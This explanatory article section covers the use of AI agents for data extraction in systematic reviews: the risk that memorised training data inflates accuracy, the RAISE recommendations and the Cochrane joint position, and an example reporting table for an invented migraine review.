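Models may also have seen the test papers during training. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, compare this to a medical student who scores 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper, while another scores 68% without cheating. The training data may also have included the published meta-analysis, so an agent could reproduce its numbers, including its errors, and those errors would count as correct in a test that used the meta-analysis as its reference.

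According to Gartlehner, nobody knows how much memorisation inflates accuracy. It is a particular concern when a team tests an agent on old, well-known trials and then uses it for new ones. Teams can reduce the risk by testing on papers published after the model's training data ends. They can also change a few numbers in a copy of an older paper and see whether the agent returns the altered values. If it returns the originals, it isn't relying on the document.

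### What current guidance requires

The most detailed guidance is RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations by more than 30 authors from organisations around the world. According to Thomas and Hair's presentation, *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, the first version appeared in September 2024 as a single paper, and the second in summer 2025 as three. The three papers cover, in order, everyone's responsibilities, how to build and evaluate tools, and how to choose and use them. The group had updated the papers twice more and submitted them to a journal by the time of the presentation, which the National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026) dates to 23 April 2026.

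RAISE 3 asks reviewers to examine five things before they use a tool: its purpose, the origin of its training and test data, its validation, whether the team can use it properly, and its documentation and terms. Flemyng lists reasons to stop at this stage, such as no published validation in a relevant context, performance claims that come only from the developer, or no way to audit the output.

For all tools based on large language models, the current recommendation is to "proceed with mitigations". Flemyng says this means either having people verify the output or validating the tool within the review. Thomas and Hair are stricter about data extraction, which they list among the tasks that need validation within the review. A team that tests the tool on its own review and also has people verify the entries would satisfy both interpretations.

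In November 2025, Cochrane adopted a joint position with the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health research) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. In it, Flemyng and colleagues hold review authors responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. Review authors must justify using the tool in their particular review, maintain human oversight and state their plans in the protocol. They may rely on an evaluation from a review of similar scope, but may need to run their own pilot if they are uncertain. The statement refers to RAISE version 2.1, which was still in development at the time, and recommends always using the latest version.

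Health technology assessment agencies, which advise health systems on which treatments to pay for, have said less about extraction specifically. *Beyond Automation* summarises a 2024 position statement in which NICE, the English agency, says AI should support people's work, not replace it. The article also wrongly credits RAISE 2 to NICE, so anyone preparing a submission should consult NICE's own statement. Claudia Lenkewitz of the German agency IQWiG is one of the RAISE authors, and a staff member at Canada's Drug Agency helped write *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2025), a statement by a Cochrane methods group. Their involvement doesn't make either document their agency's policy.

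### The record to publish

Flemyng and colleagues require authors to disclose any AI that makes or suggests judgements, including AI that extracts bibliographic, numerical or qualitative data. Authors should report which tool and version they used, when and for what purpose they used it, why they considered it suitable, how they checked it, what its limitations are and any interests they have in it. Where possible, they should also publish the prompts, outputs, data and code. The table combines these requirements with the results of a local test for an invented review.

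| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool and dates | Name of the agent, exact model version, parsing software; all runs between 3 and 5 November 2026 |
| Purpose | Extraction of 40 items from each of 120 migraine trials |
| Instructions | Version 3 of the item definitions and prompts, in a supplement |
| Test sample | 300 items, 5 from each of 60 trials; 10 other trials used for writing prompts |
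| Reference | Two independent extractors and a blinded adjudicator |
| Disagreements | 31: agent wrong in 9, people wrong in 17, both wrong in 2, neither wrong in 3 |
| Agreements checked | 60 of 269, with no errors found |
| Major errors by the agent | 2 of 300 (0.7%); upper 95% limit 2.1%, before allowing for clustering |
| Condition set in advance | Upper limit below 2% for leaving entries unchecked |
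| Decision | Condition not met, so a person verifies every entry |
| Effect on the results | Main meta-analysis rerun with each kind of error found in the test |
| Limitations | No scanned papers in the sample; most trials older than the model |
| Interests | None of the authors has a financial interest in the tool |

Reporting the number of agreements checked lets readers judge how many shared errors could remain. Here, even with no errors found in 60, the error rate could be nearly 5%, or about 13 wrong items among the 269.

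Interests can be institutional as well as personal. Gartlehner is affiliated with RTI International and discloses that it bought equity in 2024 in Nested Knowledge, one of the first two tools CESAR selected.

The most useful supplement is a file that lists, for every tested item, the agent's entry, the human entry and the adjudicator's decision. Another team could then count errors by its own definitions, look up the kinds of item it needs, and decide whether the results are relevant enough to justify using the same agent.
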